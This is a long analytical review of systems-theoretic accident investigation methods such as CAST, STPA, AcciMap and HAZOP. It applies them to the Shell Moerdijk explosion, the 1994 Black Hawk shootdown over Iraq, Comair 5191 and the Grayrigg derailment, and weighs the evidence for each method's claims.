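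Shell trained its operators to "stabilize, slow down and stop" when a process went outside its limits. During a restart, though, some readings stay outside their limits for a while, and the policy allowed operators to carry on if there was no danger. To use that exception safely, they needed to know which readings were dangerous, but the work instructions did not give the critical limits. Leveson comments that such policies do little for safety and that companies use them to blame operators after an accident.

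The nitrogen figures are the best evidence that the trouble began at a level above the operators. After the accident, Shell calculated that the unit needed about 1,700 kilograms of nitrogen an hour. The design called for only 475, or 28 per cent of that, and on the night of the accident about 240 were flowing, half the design figure. Training the operators to follow the design would therefore not have solved the problem.

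### A belief from 1977

The operators' poor information goes back to 1977, when Shell engineers warmed ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst they used at the time and found no reaction. From then on, people at Shell regarded ethylbenzene as harmless in this process. Designers, safety engineers, managers and operators all had the same flawed process model.

The catalyst changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test. In 2011 the supplier altered its production process, which left considerably more hexavalent chromium compounds in the pellets. A careful reader could have worked this out from the product's safety sheet, but the supplier did not point it out because the new pellets still met the agreed specification. When the plant's staff screened the new catalyst for risks in 2014, they assumed it had the same properties as the old one and did no laboratory tests.

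Three safety studies also missed the reaction. The first, in 1997, covered production and the later hydrogen stage but not heating. The second, in 2000, covered the ten scenarios per plant that Dutch law required, out of possibly thousands, and left this unit out because it was considered low-risk. For the third, in 2010 and 2011, the plant's safety engineers used a method intended for the environmental effects of substances, which was unsuitable for a complex catalyst. Each team chose what to examine partly because it believed ethylbenzene was safe, so none of the studies could correct that belief.

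Two runaways had occurred earlier. At Moerdijk in 1999, hydrogen entered a reactor too fast. In 2010, at a plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, the temperature rose hundreds of degrees above the design limit during heating. The Nanhai operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell investigated and attributed the runaway to a hydrogen leak. The Nanhai plant avoided an explosion partly because the operators had circulated the liquid for six hours before heating and opened the gas outlet in time. Before the Moerdijk explosion, operators circulated the liquid for about 45 minutes. After the Nanhai investigation, Shell was advised to reassess the single central pump, which made the flows hard to control, but apparently nobody did.

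The work instructions got worse from one restart to the next. Panel operators adapted the latest ones from the 2011 version, which others had adapted from the 2007 version. They did not use the designers' manual because they found it too detailed and hard to understand. The manual set a maximum heating rate of 30°C an hour, but the instructions no longer included this limit, and the operators and a process engineer agreed on 50°C. Someone had also cut the nitrogen flow from the instructions while trying to keep only the essentials. Staff at Shell Projects and Technology, who had the missing information, approved the result.

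Analyzing the levels above the operators leads to recommendations such as testing each new catalyst and having engineers help write the instructions, whereas an investigation that stopped at the operators would have recommended better training. It also helps explain why managers thought the process was safe. They judged its safety mainly by the number of leaks, which had fallen sharply, but that number could not measure the risk of a reaction that nobody expected inside a sealed reactor.

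### The regulators

Dutch inspectors mainly checked whether a company had a suitable safety management system and followed it. They left the company to find its own technical shortcomings. Of the 72 companies in the province under the same major-accident rules, Shell Moerdijk ranked highest for risk. It also had one of the best scores for safety management, and inspectors recorded only one violation there between 2010 and 2014.

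A good score could lead to fewer inspection days, which gave inspectors less chance to discover that the score was too high. In 2011 inspectors rated the plant's hazard identification "moderate" and did not return to check whether it had improved. They also chose not to treat some shortcomings as violations, including incomplete or outdated accident scenarios.

Inspectors had little time, and the plant's safety report ran to about 1,000 pages. It would be unreasonable to expect them to discover a chemical reaction that Shell's own specialists considered impossible. Leveson's better point is that they could have checked much more easily whether the plant was following Shell's format for work instructions and its rule about who could start up a unit.

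The analysis also covers the emergency response, which Leveson considers mostly effective. The first alert to mobile phones went out an hour after the explosion and did not reach everyone. Some emergency teams shared information on WhatsApp instead of the national crisis system, so others could not use that information. Leveson wants to know why they preferred WhatsApp, because the answer could help improve the official system.

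### Coordination, change and recommendations

After examining each controller, the analyst looks for problems between them. At Moerdijk the operators sometimes controlled the temperature by hand and the software controlled it at other times, which could have left the operators unsure whether they or the software were in control. Two people from different contractors were working next to a unit during its restart. The supplier knew that the catalyst had changed, but its customer did not.

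Leveson thinks accidents usually follow a change. Shell had a procedure for assessing the risks of changes, but its staff did not apply it to the new heating rate or the missing nitrogen requirement. The Board did not establish why, but small edits to a document may not have looked like changes to the plant.

Some of Leveson's recommendations are specific enough to act on. She recommends that Shell automate more of the restart and that its contracts require suppliers to announce changes that might affect safety. Shell should also write down the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and choose indicators that show when one no longer holds. An indicator that tracked the catalyst's composition, for example, might have led someone to repeat the 1977 test.

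Other recommendations, such as improving audits or reviewing the safety management system, are much vaguer. Leveson leaves it to a chemical engineer to fix the reactor's design. She does not rank her recommendations, so a plant manager would still have to decide which to carry out first.

She says her recommendations resemble the Safety Board's but are more extensive and detailed, and she considers the Board's report much better than most. The Board's investigators had collected nearly all of these facts without CAST, so the case shows that CAST can organise a large body of evidence, but not that investigators would have found more with it.

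### When the record gives no reason

The Safety Board did not explain why the control system was set up to help operators in normal production but not in a restart. Leveson attributes the decision mainly to the designers' mistaken belief that such a runaway was impossible. She still lists questions for investigators, including whether cost was a factor, whether the designers cared more about productivity, whether automation was impractical, and whether anyone studied if people could do the job by hand. She also lists questions about the missing emergency stop button, the small number of temperature sensors and the choice of operators.

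This is one of the method's most useful features, because different answers call for different remedies. If the plant had no operators with restart experience, it needed to train some. If it had them but the manager did not know the rule, the manager needed better information. An analyst who writes only "inadequate staffing" does not show which of these was the problem.

The questions are most useful while an investigation is still open and somebody can answer them. In a reanalysis of a finished report they stay unanswered, as several dozen did at Moerdijk. The largest gaps concerned the decisions of higher management. Frank Verschueren, who drew an AcciMap of the same accident, found little information about them. Both methods are meant to help explain decisions at that level, but neither can make up for interviews that investigators did not conduct.

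An analyst can also fill gaps in the evidence with conclusions. The Board's report does not mention a corporate safety programme at Shell, so Leveson works out what a good corporate safety department would have done and lists Shell's failures to do it. She also says that the group overseeing safety at that level "was not effective". She may be right, but her evidence is mostly that the accident happened. In STAMP, every accident has the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent it. If that is true by definition, the accident alone is not enough to tell which department was at fault.

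### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Leveson quotes the inquiry into the Clapham Junction collision, which said there is "almost no human action or decision that cannot be made to look ..." afterwards. To counter this bias, she assumes that, with very few exceptions, people do not do things they expect to cause an accident. The analyst then asks why each action made sense at the time. She treats phrases such as "he could have" and "she should have" as signs of hindsight bias.

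She follows this advice well for the operators. Their decision to add heat seems less reckless given that the screens did not show the rate of increase and everyone believed the liquid was inert. She is less generous to people higher up. She writes that inspectors "could have observed" that changes to the plant had escaped risk analysis, the kind of phrase she warns against. She also describes the plant's safety engineers as treating their work as little more than a formality. Managers and inspectors also have process models and work under pressure, so the method requires the same patience with them.

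Shell's investigators attributed the Nanhai incident to a hydrogen leak and recommended changes to the hydrogen system, though in hindsight it looks like a clear warning about ethylbenzene. Leveson writes in 2026 that the change of catalyst "had led to similar incidents" at other Shell installations. This wording makes the warning sound more definite than it was, since her earlier, longer analysis contains only the official finding of a leak and the operators' suspicion.

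Asking why an action made sense also cannot fully remove the bias, because the analyst has already used the outcome to decide which actions to examine. Studying restarts that ended safely would help. The unit's 2011 restart was also difficult to control but did not end in an explosion. Comparing it with the 2014 restart could show which of the many problems in 2014 were new and which had existed for years.

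### Several methods, one accident report

*Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) describes the project for which Leveson wrote her analysis. Volunteers from government, universities and industry applied different methods to past accidents, mostly using published reports. The organisers wanted to help investigators choose a method for their purpose, not to name a best one. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran the project and reports that six of the original eleven teams finished.

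The Moerdijk team left working notes with the Joint Research Centre. Leveson used CAST and Verschueren used AcciMap. Bert Wolting used Storybuilder, a database of the paths that led to many accidents. Tanja Heinimaa covered STEP, a chart of what each person or machine did over time, but relied mainly on an earlier Finnish study and did not analyse Moerdijk in detail. None of the methods was called root cause analysis, although Storybuilder is supposed to identify "direct and root causes".

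The notes contain opinions and no measurements. Leveson wrote that CAST "provides much more useful information than other methods" and that dozens of earlier evaluations supported this. Verschueren, who led the group, noted that this still had to be proven in other cases, and a colleague also asked for proof. Verschueren was also lukewarm about the AcciMap, which he thought might be less a method than a framework that encourages investigators to look higher in an organisation. Wolting thought the other methods' diagrams were easier for readers to understand, but agreed that CAST could give a broader analysis.

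Leveson acknowledged that a CAST analysis is long and has no simple picture to summarise it. She added that some members of the US National Transportation Safety Board had criticised the number of recommendations in a CAST analysis of an Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco. In the notes, Verschueren wrote that the team still had to discuss whether it could reach a consensus. As in the Lyme Bay comparison, each method had a different analyst, so the exercise could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

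### From past accidents to future ones

STPA applies the same theory to accidents that have not happened yet. It has four steps. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then model the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which those actions might occur.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which each command in the control structure could be unsafe. The command to heat the reactors at Moerdijk is an example.

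| How a command can be unsafe | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it and this creates a hazard | The operator adds heat while some pellets are dry |
| The controller does not give it when it is needed | The operator does not cut the heat when the temperature climbs steeply |
| The timing or order is wrong | The operator starts heating before the pellets are wet |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The operator keeps heating after the unit passes a safe rate |

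In the fourth step, analysts might ask why an operator would start heating too early. Perhaps the instructions give no minimum time, or no instrument shows whether the pellets are wet. The designers could make the control system block heating until the liquid had flowed steadily for long enough. A CAST analyst examines the unsafe actions that led to one accident, while an STPA team tries to cover all actions that could lead to any of the hazards.

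Such a table is easy to write after the explosion. When Shell designed the unit in the 1990s, an STPA team would probably have shared the belief that ethylbenzene was inert, so it could have dismissed the most important row, on heating dry pellets, as harmless. The team would have been more likely to notice that a device meant to keep liquid out of the flare could also trap gas, because that conflict is visible in the design. The procedure prompts people to ask questions, but they still need to know enough chemistry to answer them.

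### The fertilizer plant

Most chemical companies look for hazards in advance with a HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. A team of specialists goes through a design section by section and considers deviations from the intended conditions, such as no flow in a pipe or too much pressure in a vessel. Leveson considers HAZOP a very powerful technique. She also says that very few scientific studies have compared it with STPA, and that many comparisons are between expert HAZOP teams and people who are new to STPA.

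The study Leveson considers the best is by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas (August 2022), and MIT lists it as a blind study. It examined a system that removed carbon dioxide at a real fertilizer plant and had both automatic and human controls. A HAZOP team had analysed the design before the plant started up, and a hydrogen fire later broke out. An STPA team then analysed the same system, using only information available before startup. By her account, neither team knew about the fire or the flaws behind it, and both included people with more than ten years' experience of their method.

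The HAZOP produced 436 actions, most of them about alarms, interlocks, control actions, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". Independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team still missed that a valve had to cut off the seal gas supply when the methanator, a reactor in the same plant, shut down automatically. The design did not provide for this, which contributed to the fire.

The STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrective actions the plant later adopted. Both the STPA and HAZOP teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve. The study found that the HAZOP had not adequately considered several other kinds of problem, including missing logic in the automatic controls, conflicting commands from two controllers, and an automatic shutdown that works in every situation except one. These resemble the flaws at Moerdijk, where equipment worked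 as intended but was dangerous in combination.

The STPA team succeeded even though it was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well. It could ask people who knew the system only questions that arose from the analysis, and the answers could not draw on anything learned after the plant started up.

The study's weakness is its choice of case. The researchers applied STPA after an accident that the HAZOP had failed to foresee, so the comparison could not favor HAZOP. Suppose that HAZOP finds 90 of every 100 serious flaws, that engineers fix those, and that STPA would find 80 of every 100, regardless of which ones HAZOP finds. Accidents will then come from the ten flaws that HAZOP missed. If researchers pick one of those accidents for a comparison, HAZOP will always have missed the flaw, and STPA will have an 80% chance of finding it,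 even though STPA is the weaker method overall.

Results from a single plant are also weak evidence of how often either method succeeds. A method that produces enough warnings will eventually include the right one. Leveson reports the number of HAZOP actions but not the number of STPA recommendations, so readers cannot tell how many of the STPA recommendations were unnecessary.

Thomas, one of the study's authors, co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson and has an obvious interest in the method's success. Neither the MIT listing nor Leveson's account gives the other three authors' ties to either method. Leveson wrote the detailed account herself, and her paper declares no competing interests. These ties don't make the result wrong, but a repetition by people with no stake in STPA would be stronger evidence than another study by people connected to it.

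The study tests how well analysts can identify hazards in advance, with HAZOP as the comparison method. It does not show that CAST explains past accidents better than root cause analysis, because the researchers used neither. They judged the two teams by comparing each team's results with the corrective actions taken after the fire, so an ordinary investigation had already found the missing cut-off.

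A fairer comparison would start with new plants, before anyone knew which would have accidents. Separate teams would analyse each design with HAZOP and with STPA, and the researchers would count unnecessary warnings as well as flaws. Leveson calls for more comparisons of the two methods in the process industry, including their costs. She accepts that STAMP may not be the answer, but insists that the industry's tools, some of them sixty years old, need updating to match its technology.

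## Two Black Hawks shot down over Iraq in 1994: the methods in aviation

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the fighter pilots were experienced, and an American radar aircraft was monitoring the area. For almost three years a US-led coalition had patrolled a no-fly zone there to keep Iraqi aircraft away from Kurdish refugees and relief workers. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew.

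The military was well aware of the risk of friendly fire and had set up many controls against it, whereas nobody at Moerdijk expected the reaction that destroyed the plant. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses STAMP to explain why the military's controls did not work.

### The controls on paper

The control structure ran from the President and the Secretary of Defense through the US commander in Europe to a combined task force in Turkey. Below the task force, it split into two branches. An Army coordination centre directed the helicopters, which carried people and supplies to the Kurds. An air headquarters directed the fighters and the AWACS, a Boeing 707 converted into a radar aircraft. The air headquarters also had tactical control of the helicopters inside the zone, so their crews answered to both branches.

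Leveson lists safety constraints for each level. The task force had to write rules and plans that would prevent friendly fire, and check that people followed them. The AWACS crew had to track every aircraft in the zone and warn fighter pilots who were targeting a friendly one. The fighter pilots had to know who was in the zone and obey the rules of engagement, which set out what a pilot must do before firing.

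Those rules were meant to slow a pilot down. A pilot who met an unidentified aircraft had to report it to an officer on the AWACS who represented the air commander and could stop an attack. Fighters normally stayed above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400. Every aircraft carried a transponder that answered coded radio queries, so other crews could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Each Black Hawk also had six American flags painted on it. AWACS crews came to Turkey for only about thirty days at a time, so instructors flew with each new crew on its first mission to explain how things were actually done.

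### Seven minutes

The Black Hawks entered the zone about an hour before the fighters and landed at Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq where the Army had a headquarters. They then left for Irbil, much deeper in the zone, carrying a party of senior officers and officials. The pilots reported their route to the AWACS in code, as "Whiskey" to "Lima". When the helicopters flew into the mountains, their radar returns faded. The AWACS surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to mark their last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after sixty seconds.

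The fighter pilots had orders to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft before anyone else went in. Two minutes after entering, the lead pilot picked up something low and slow on his radar. He queried its transponder in one mode and got no friendly reply. In another mode, he got the right reply for about a second, then nothing. An AWACS controller told him there was no radar contact there. When he reported it again, the controller answered "hits there", which meant the controller now had a radar return too. The controller would have said "paint there" if he had known the aircraft was friendly.

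The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour and about 1,000 feet to one side, looked at a booklet of silhouettes, and announced two Hinds. His wingman radioed "Tally two". The leader took this as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired at one of the helicopters, about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

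### What each of them believed

Everyone involved had a process model of the airspace, and these models contradicted one another.

| Who | What they believed | What was true | Why they believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilots | No friendly aircraft had entered the zone yet | The Black Hawks had entered an hour earlier | Written orders put the fighters first, and two officers told the lead pilot that nothing had changed |
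| AWACS controller who had spoken to the helicopters | They were staying near the border | They were on their way to Irbil | They usually went only to Zakhu, and he did not know which town "Lima" was |
| Air commander's representative on the AWACS | The helicopters had landed, and the fighter pilots would consult him before firing | They were in the air, and the pilots did not consult him | This was his understanding of helicopter operations and of the rules |
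| Helicopter crews | The AWACS crew was following their route | Nobody was | They had reported the route by radio |
| Task force commander | The AWACS crews tracked helicopters, and every fighter squadron had the helicopters' flight times | The F-15 squadron did not have the times | He had often flown on the helicopters, and he attended briefings of an F-16 squadron that did have them |

Gaps in the fighter pilots' information and training make their mistake easier to understand. Leveson counts several occasions that morning when they could have learned about the Black Hawks from a document or an officer but did not. Their training had not prepared them to recognise the helicopters. Only five per cent of the slides in their last session showed helicopters, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground. None showed a Black Hawk with the external fuel tanks that made it look like a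 Hind. When the accident board had other pilots repeat the pass, those pilots could not identify the Black Hawks or see any flags.

That test shows that the visual check could not have worked at that speed and distance. But a pilot who could not tell what he was looking at had no grounds to fire. Leveson severely criticizes the lead pilot for not reporting to the officer on the AWACS, establishing that the helicopters had hostile intent, or making a second pass. The helicopters were slow and posed no threat to him, so he was not dealing with an emergency. Scott Snook, the historian of the case, and congressional investigators mention rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone ten to fifteen minutes later and might have shot the helicopters down themselves. Leveson reports this but holds that nobody can know the pilot's motive.

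### Two services and one zone

Many of the false beliefs arose from mismatches between Army and Air Force procedures. About two years earlier, someone at the air headquarters had decided that aircraft should switch to a different transponder code inside the zone. The daily orders printed for the Air Force units included the change, but the electronic version sent to the Army helicopter base left it out. The helicopter crews therefore used the wrong code in the zone for about two years, and the AWACS controllers could see this but did not correct them.

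The code may not have mattered on the day. The accident board blamed it for one of the failed queries, while an Air Force task force concluded that the fighters should have received a reply whatever the code. Nobody has explained the failure in the second mode, even after engineers took the equipment apart and crews re-enacted the encounter.

The radios were also incompatible, because the fighters had anti-jamming sets that most of the Army helicopters lacked. The task force commander testified that the helicopters stayed on the frequency for aircraft outside the zone as a safety measure. But nobody told the people who wrote the F-15 procedures, and their list of aircraft that needed ordinary radio left out the Black Hawk. Leveson found this explanation in only one source, a book by Joan Piper, a victim's mother who had attended the hearings. Without it, the helicopter crews would appear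 to have just forgotten to change frequency.

The task force commander approved the flight to Irbil the day before, and his staff told the Army but not the air headquarters that planned the fighters' flights. Staff of the F-16 squadrons collected the helicopter schedules themselves, because their pilots often flew low and might meet a helicopter, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not. A post linking the Army and the air headquarters had disappeared in a 1991 reorganisation, and nobody had taken over its duties.

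Leveson looks closely at places where two controllers share a process or where their areas meet. The AWACS had one controller for aircraft on their way to and from the zone and another for aircraft inside it. The first had spoken to the helicopter crews, but the one responsible for the zone never had. The surveillance officer thought she had to identify aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, the zone's southern edge, while other controllers thought she did so everywhere. Each of them could do the job as they understood it and still leave the helicopters to someone else.

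Adding a controller can therefore make a system less safe if nobody settles who decides what. Leveson gives the example of two aircraft that collided over southern Germany in 2002. The automatic collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave the pilots conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. If both had followed the same source, the aircraft would have missed each other.

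### How the controls wore away

The written procedure required the first AWACS controller to hand the helicopters over to the second when they entered the zone. But most flights went only to Zakhu and spent a few minutes inside, and the crews had come to think that two handovers in such a short time weren't worth the trouble. Skipping them saved work and did no harm until a flight went further than usual. This is the kind of drift Rasmussen described.

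Leveson adds the idea of asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a control structure changes while the parts that depend on it stay the same. AWACS crews had stopped using the code names for places, but helicopter pilots still used them to report their routes. After the shootdown, the controller had to search for the card that showed where "Lima" was. Neither group's actions looked reckless to its own members, since the pilots were following the procedure and the controllers had dropped a step that seemed to have no use.

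The instructors were supposed to correct such gaps, but that morning one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep. Leveson doubts that their absence made much difference, since the crew was mostly following local habit. A crew member testified that an instructor had told them about the helicopters, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them," so an instructor on duty could have taught the new crew the same habit.

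Piper reports testimony that six months before the accident, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The helicopter pilots got new radios after the accident.

### What the official inquiries concluded

William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, summarized the accident board's 21 volumes in four points: the fighter pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew failed to intervene, the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations, and the transponder systems failed. A separate Air Force task force of more than 120 people named two breakdowns in individual performance, one by the AWACS crew and one by the fighter pilots. Leveson argues that simplifying the accident in this way prevents people from learning from it.

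The contrast is less sharp than Leveson makes it. The third of Perry's four points is about organisation. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the accident board's report focused on problems of command and control. Leveson herself writes that the investigation identified 130 factors, and she takes much of her evidence from it. The focus narrowed mostly afterwards, in the summaries and the courtroom.

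The military had also made many of the changes a systems analyst would recommend, years before the systems analysis of the shootdown was published. It required AWACS control of all flights in the zone, had controllers broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters, retrained every AWACS crew, and put the fighters and helicopters on a common frequency.

Her analysis mainly adds the connections, explaining why the helicopter crews were on the wrong frequency and why the commander saw no sign of trouble. STAMP helped by prompting her to look for those explanations, but she also had two books by people who had studied the case for years. Nobody gave the same evidence to a second team using root cause analysis (RCA), so we can't tell from this case whether RCA would have found less.

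### Who answers for 26 deaths

A court-martial tried one officer, the senior director on the AWACS, and acquitted him. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998).

A relative of one of the dead might well object that a system explanation leaves nobody to answer for the deaths, if the pilots acted on false information, the controllers on local habit and the commander on misleading impressions. Leveson partly concedes this. She writes that the more one knows about an accident, the harder it is to find one person responsible, and that STAMP models will probably be of little use in lawsuits. In one hearing, for example, the hearing officer recommended no action against the task force's chief of staff because, among other reasons, the chief of staff was new, had concentrated on what his commander told him to, and had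 relied on experienced colonels. Each reason is fair, but together, as Leveson remarks, they give the impression that nobody was in charge.

She replies that learning from an accident and assigning responsibility for it are separate tasks. Blame is a legal or moral idea, not an engineering one. At the hearing on whether to charge the wingman with 26 counts of negligent homicide, the central question was whether he said "Tally two" before or after his leader announced the attack. The answer may decide his guilt, but it hardly matters for preventing another shootdown, because the phrase was ambiguous either way.

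The threat of punishment also makes testimony less reliable. The wingman first told investigators he had identified the helicopters as neither friendly nor hostile. Six months later, at his hearing, he said he could identify them as Hinds. Leveson repeatedly leaves questions open because the witnesses were facing prison. For this reason, US civil aviation has a reporting system that gives pilots some protection from punishment when they report their own mistakes.

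She accepts punishment for gross negligence, at any level from operator to senior manager. For other mistakes, she favours the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's suggestion that holding people accountable should mean making them responsible for fixing the problem that led to the mistake.

This is a good answer to the claim that systems analysts excuse everyone, but somebody still has to decide what counts as gross negligence, and STAMP contains no test for it. Leveson's chapter contains evidence that either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer could use. The lead pilot attacked after a few glances of about a second each, without consulting the officer he was supposed to consult, although he had plenty of time. But nearly everyone had told him that the zone was empty of friendly aircraft.

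Learning from an accident and assigning blame also overlap, because discipline is a control. Leveson lists disciplinary action against people who break written rules among the controls meant to prevent friendly fire. She also criticises the command for failing to control the F-15 pilots, whose close calls had led to a safety meeting a week before the shootdown. An analyst who takes that criticism seriously has to ask whether earlier offenders were punished too lightly, which is a question about blame as much as about learning.

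It also does not help the families to hear that assigning responsibility is a separate task if nobody does it properly. GAO did not judge whether the disciplinary action in this case was appropriate, and the Defense Department prevented it from interviewing key officials in the military justice process. A control structure could help, since it records who was supposed to do what. After 1991, for instance, the task force's leaders had a duty to update the operations plan, and the accident board found no evidence that anyone had done so. Used this way, a systems analysis would add senior people to those who have to explain themselves, though a court or a commander would still have to decide what they deserve.

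### Comair flight 5191

A civil accident raised a similar disagreement about where to stop tracing causes. On 27 August 2006 the pilots of Comair flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the pilots' failure to use the available cues to work out where they were and to check that they were on the right runway. It named as contributing factors the pilots' off-topic conversation while taxiing and the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing.

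*Engineering a Safer World* summarises Paul Nelson's master's thesis at Lund University, in which he reanalysed the accident with CAST. He examined why the pilots' picture of the airport was wrong and why nobody had corrected it. Temporary changes had altered the taxi routes, and other crews had become confused in the week before the crash, but there was no effective channel for passing this on. Some maintenance workers who taxied aircraft for engine tests had also been confused. They worried there would be an accident but did not know whom to tell.

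Nelson also found that managers had given the airport's air traffic control conflicting orders to cut its budget and to staff the tower and radar positions separately. It could not do both, so it cut the budget and ignored the staffing order, and the managers did not find out.

He concluded that the NTSB had looked for causes too narrowly and had made no recommendations to correct the underlying control structure. His strongest evidence is the confusion among other crews, because it shows that the airport layout could mislead people who were not chatting. The staffing conflict is weaker evidence. It was clearly bad management, but a second controller might not have been looking at the runway either. The NTSB also looked partly beyond the cockpit, since one of its contributing factors concerns a rule that the regulator had not made.

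### Comparisons with other aviation methods

Robert Arnold, also in a Lund thesis, applied STAMP and the Systemic Occurrence Analysis Methodology (SOAM) to the same air traffic incident. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses SOAM for such incidents. The analyst looks at the context of the events, the barriers that failed and the organisational factors behind them. In Leveson's summary, Arnold found SOAM useful and very good for explaining an incident to others, but weak on how parts of a system interact and how they change over time. He thought STAMP let the investigator examine both in more depth and look further up the organisation.

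The comparison was qualitative and covered one incident. It also depended on Arnold's own judgement of which countermeasures were useful.

A third comparison concerns a Predator B drone that crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Margaret Stringfellow, one of Leveson's students, analysed the crash using STAMP and some added prompts about human and organisational error. She compared her results with a published analysis that used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. She found every factor in the published analysis and more, especially at higher levels, such as flaws in the FAA's process for letting the drone into civil airspace. However, she could read the published analysis before doing her own, so it is not surprising that hers included all of its factors.

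None of these three studies included RCA or the AcciMap. In each study, the person who preferred STAMP had also carried out the STAMP analysis.

### Regulators and investigators in 2025 and 2026

Aviation authorities have shown more interest in using STAMP to look for hazards than to investigate accidents. MIT's list of STAMP publications includes a July 2024 report on a joint evaluation of STPA by experts from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, ICAO and NASA. They tried the method on real systems and compared it with their current approaches and with recent accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 MAX. The evaluation found benefits and limitations for both regulators and industry. Even if a regulator finds STPA useful for certifying aircraft, its country's accident investigators may not use CAST.

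CAST can also be used to examine regulation. In a January 2025 paper on the same list, Clementino Veras Neto, Rodrigo Rose and John Thomas applied it to an imaginary accident, closely based on a real incident, involving a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter. The S-92A is not certified for flights to raised helidecks under the usual US rules, but it mostly serves offshore platforms under FAA exemptions. The researchers traced the accident to unsafe decisions by crews, operators, the manufacturer and the FAA. This was research by supporters of the method, not an official investigation.

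Investigation bodies rarely explain their methods in public, so it is hard to say how many official investigators use CAST or AcciMaps, but there is little sign that either has become standard. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. The accident would have been the largest recent test of the methods, but MIT's entries up to January 2026 include no CAST analysis of it, and no AcciMap of it appears to have been published.

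The official findings nevertheless extend beyond the actions of the two crews and the controllers. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident partly to failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. According to Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026), the board discussed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, the controllers' workload, and the lack of any warning to Army crews about errors in their altimeters. As in Iraq, Army helicopters shared airspace with other aircraft under arrangements that did not keep them apart.

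A close call had occurred at the same place on 24 May 2013, when a controller trying to separate a helicopter from a regional jet accidentally turned the helicopter the wrong way, The Air Current reports. A CAST analyst would ask what happened to the information from such events, as the NTSB did. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) says that early estimates of how often aircraft came too close near the airport conflicted, so the NTSB formed a group to establish which organisations had the data and what they had done with it before the accident. Investigators can evidently ask about feedback between organisations without drawing a control structure, but they are less likely to forget the question if their method requires it.

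## The Grayrigg derailment and the Sewol ferry: one accident, several analyses

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed on a set of points near Grayrigg in Cumbria, England. All nine vehicles left the track and eight of them fell down an embankment. One passenger died, and 28 other passengers, the driver and another crew member were seriously injured. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch published a long report covering everyone from the maintenance staff to the regulator. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, used that report to analyse the accident three times, with STAMP, the AcciMap, and a model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had developed from the Swiss cheese model.

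### The points and the missed inspection

Points have two movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another, and steel stretcher bars hold those rails the right distance apart. At Grayrigg all four bars failed, one after another. Nuts worked loose, a joint on one bar gave way, and passing wheels began to strike a rail, which put heavy loads on the other bars. The left-hand movable rail then shifted towards the fixed rail beside it, and the train's wheels ran into the narrowing gap and climbed over the rails.

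Maintenance staff had found failed fastenings on one bar on 7 January and renewed them. The same joint failed again within the next five weeks, but staff reported no defects in the weekly checks up to 11 February. The local track section manager had volunteered to combine the check due on 18 February with a supervisory inspection, partly because the team was short-staffed and had little time on the track in winter. He forgot to inspect the points. Nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission, and somebody updated the records to show a completed inspection.

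The higher-level causes were at Network Rail, which manages the track. It did not fully understand what maintenance these points needed, so it had no clear standard for dealing with loose fastenings. It had also underestimated the risks of the points' design.

### Three accounts of the same evidence

The ATSB model sorts "safety factors" into five levels: the occurrence, individual actions, local conditions, risk controls and organisational influences. Underwood and Waterson added a sixth for the regulator, as the ATSB had done in some of its investigations. Their chart has few individual actions but many local conditions and weak risk controls. Its few organisational influences, especially Network Rail's approach to managing maintenance, affect many of the boxes below them.

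The AcciMap looks similar. It shows five human activities, the main ones being the reuse of old threaded fasteners and the failure to detect the faults. Arrows connect these activities to the physical decay of the points below and to management decisions above, such as the policy on track access. The national government level is empty because the official report had no information about it.

In the STAMP analysis, the hazard was a derailment due to failed points. The two safety constraints were that the parts of the points had to stay within their design limits and that maintenance had to correct any defects. The analysis then goes through each controller's responsibilities, unsafe decisions, reasons and circumstances.

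| | ATSB model | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missed inspection | An individual action, with arrows from the conditions behind it | A human activity that removed a chance to find the fault | An event that leads to questions about each controller |
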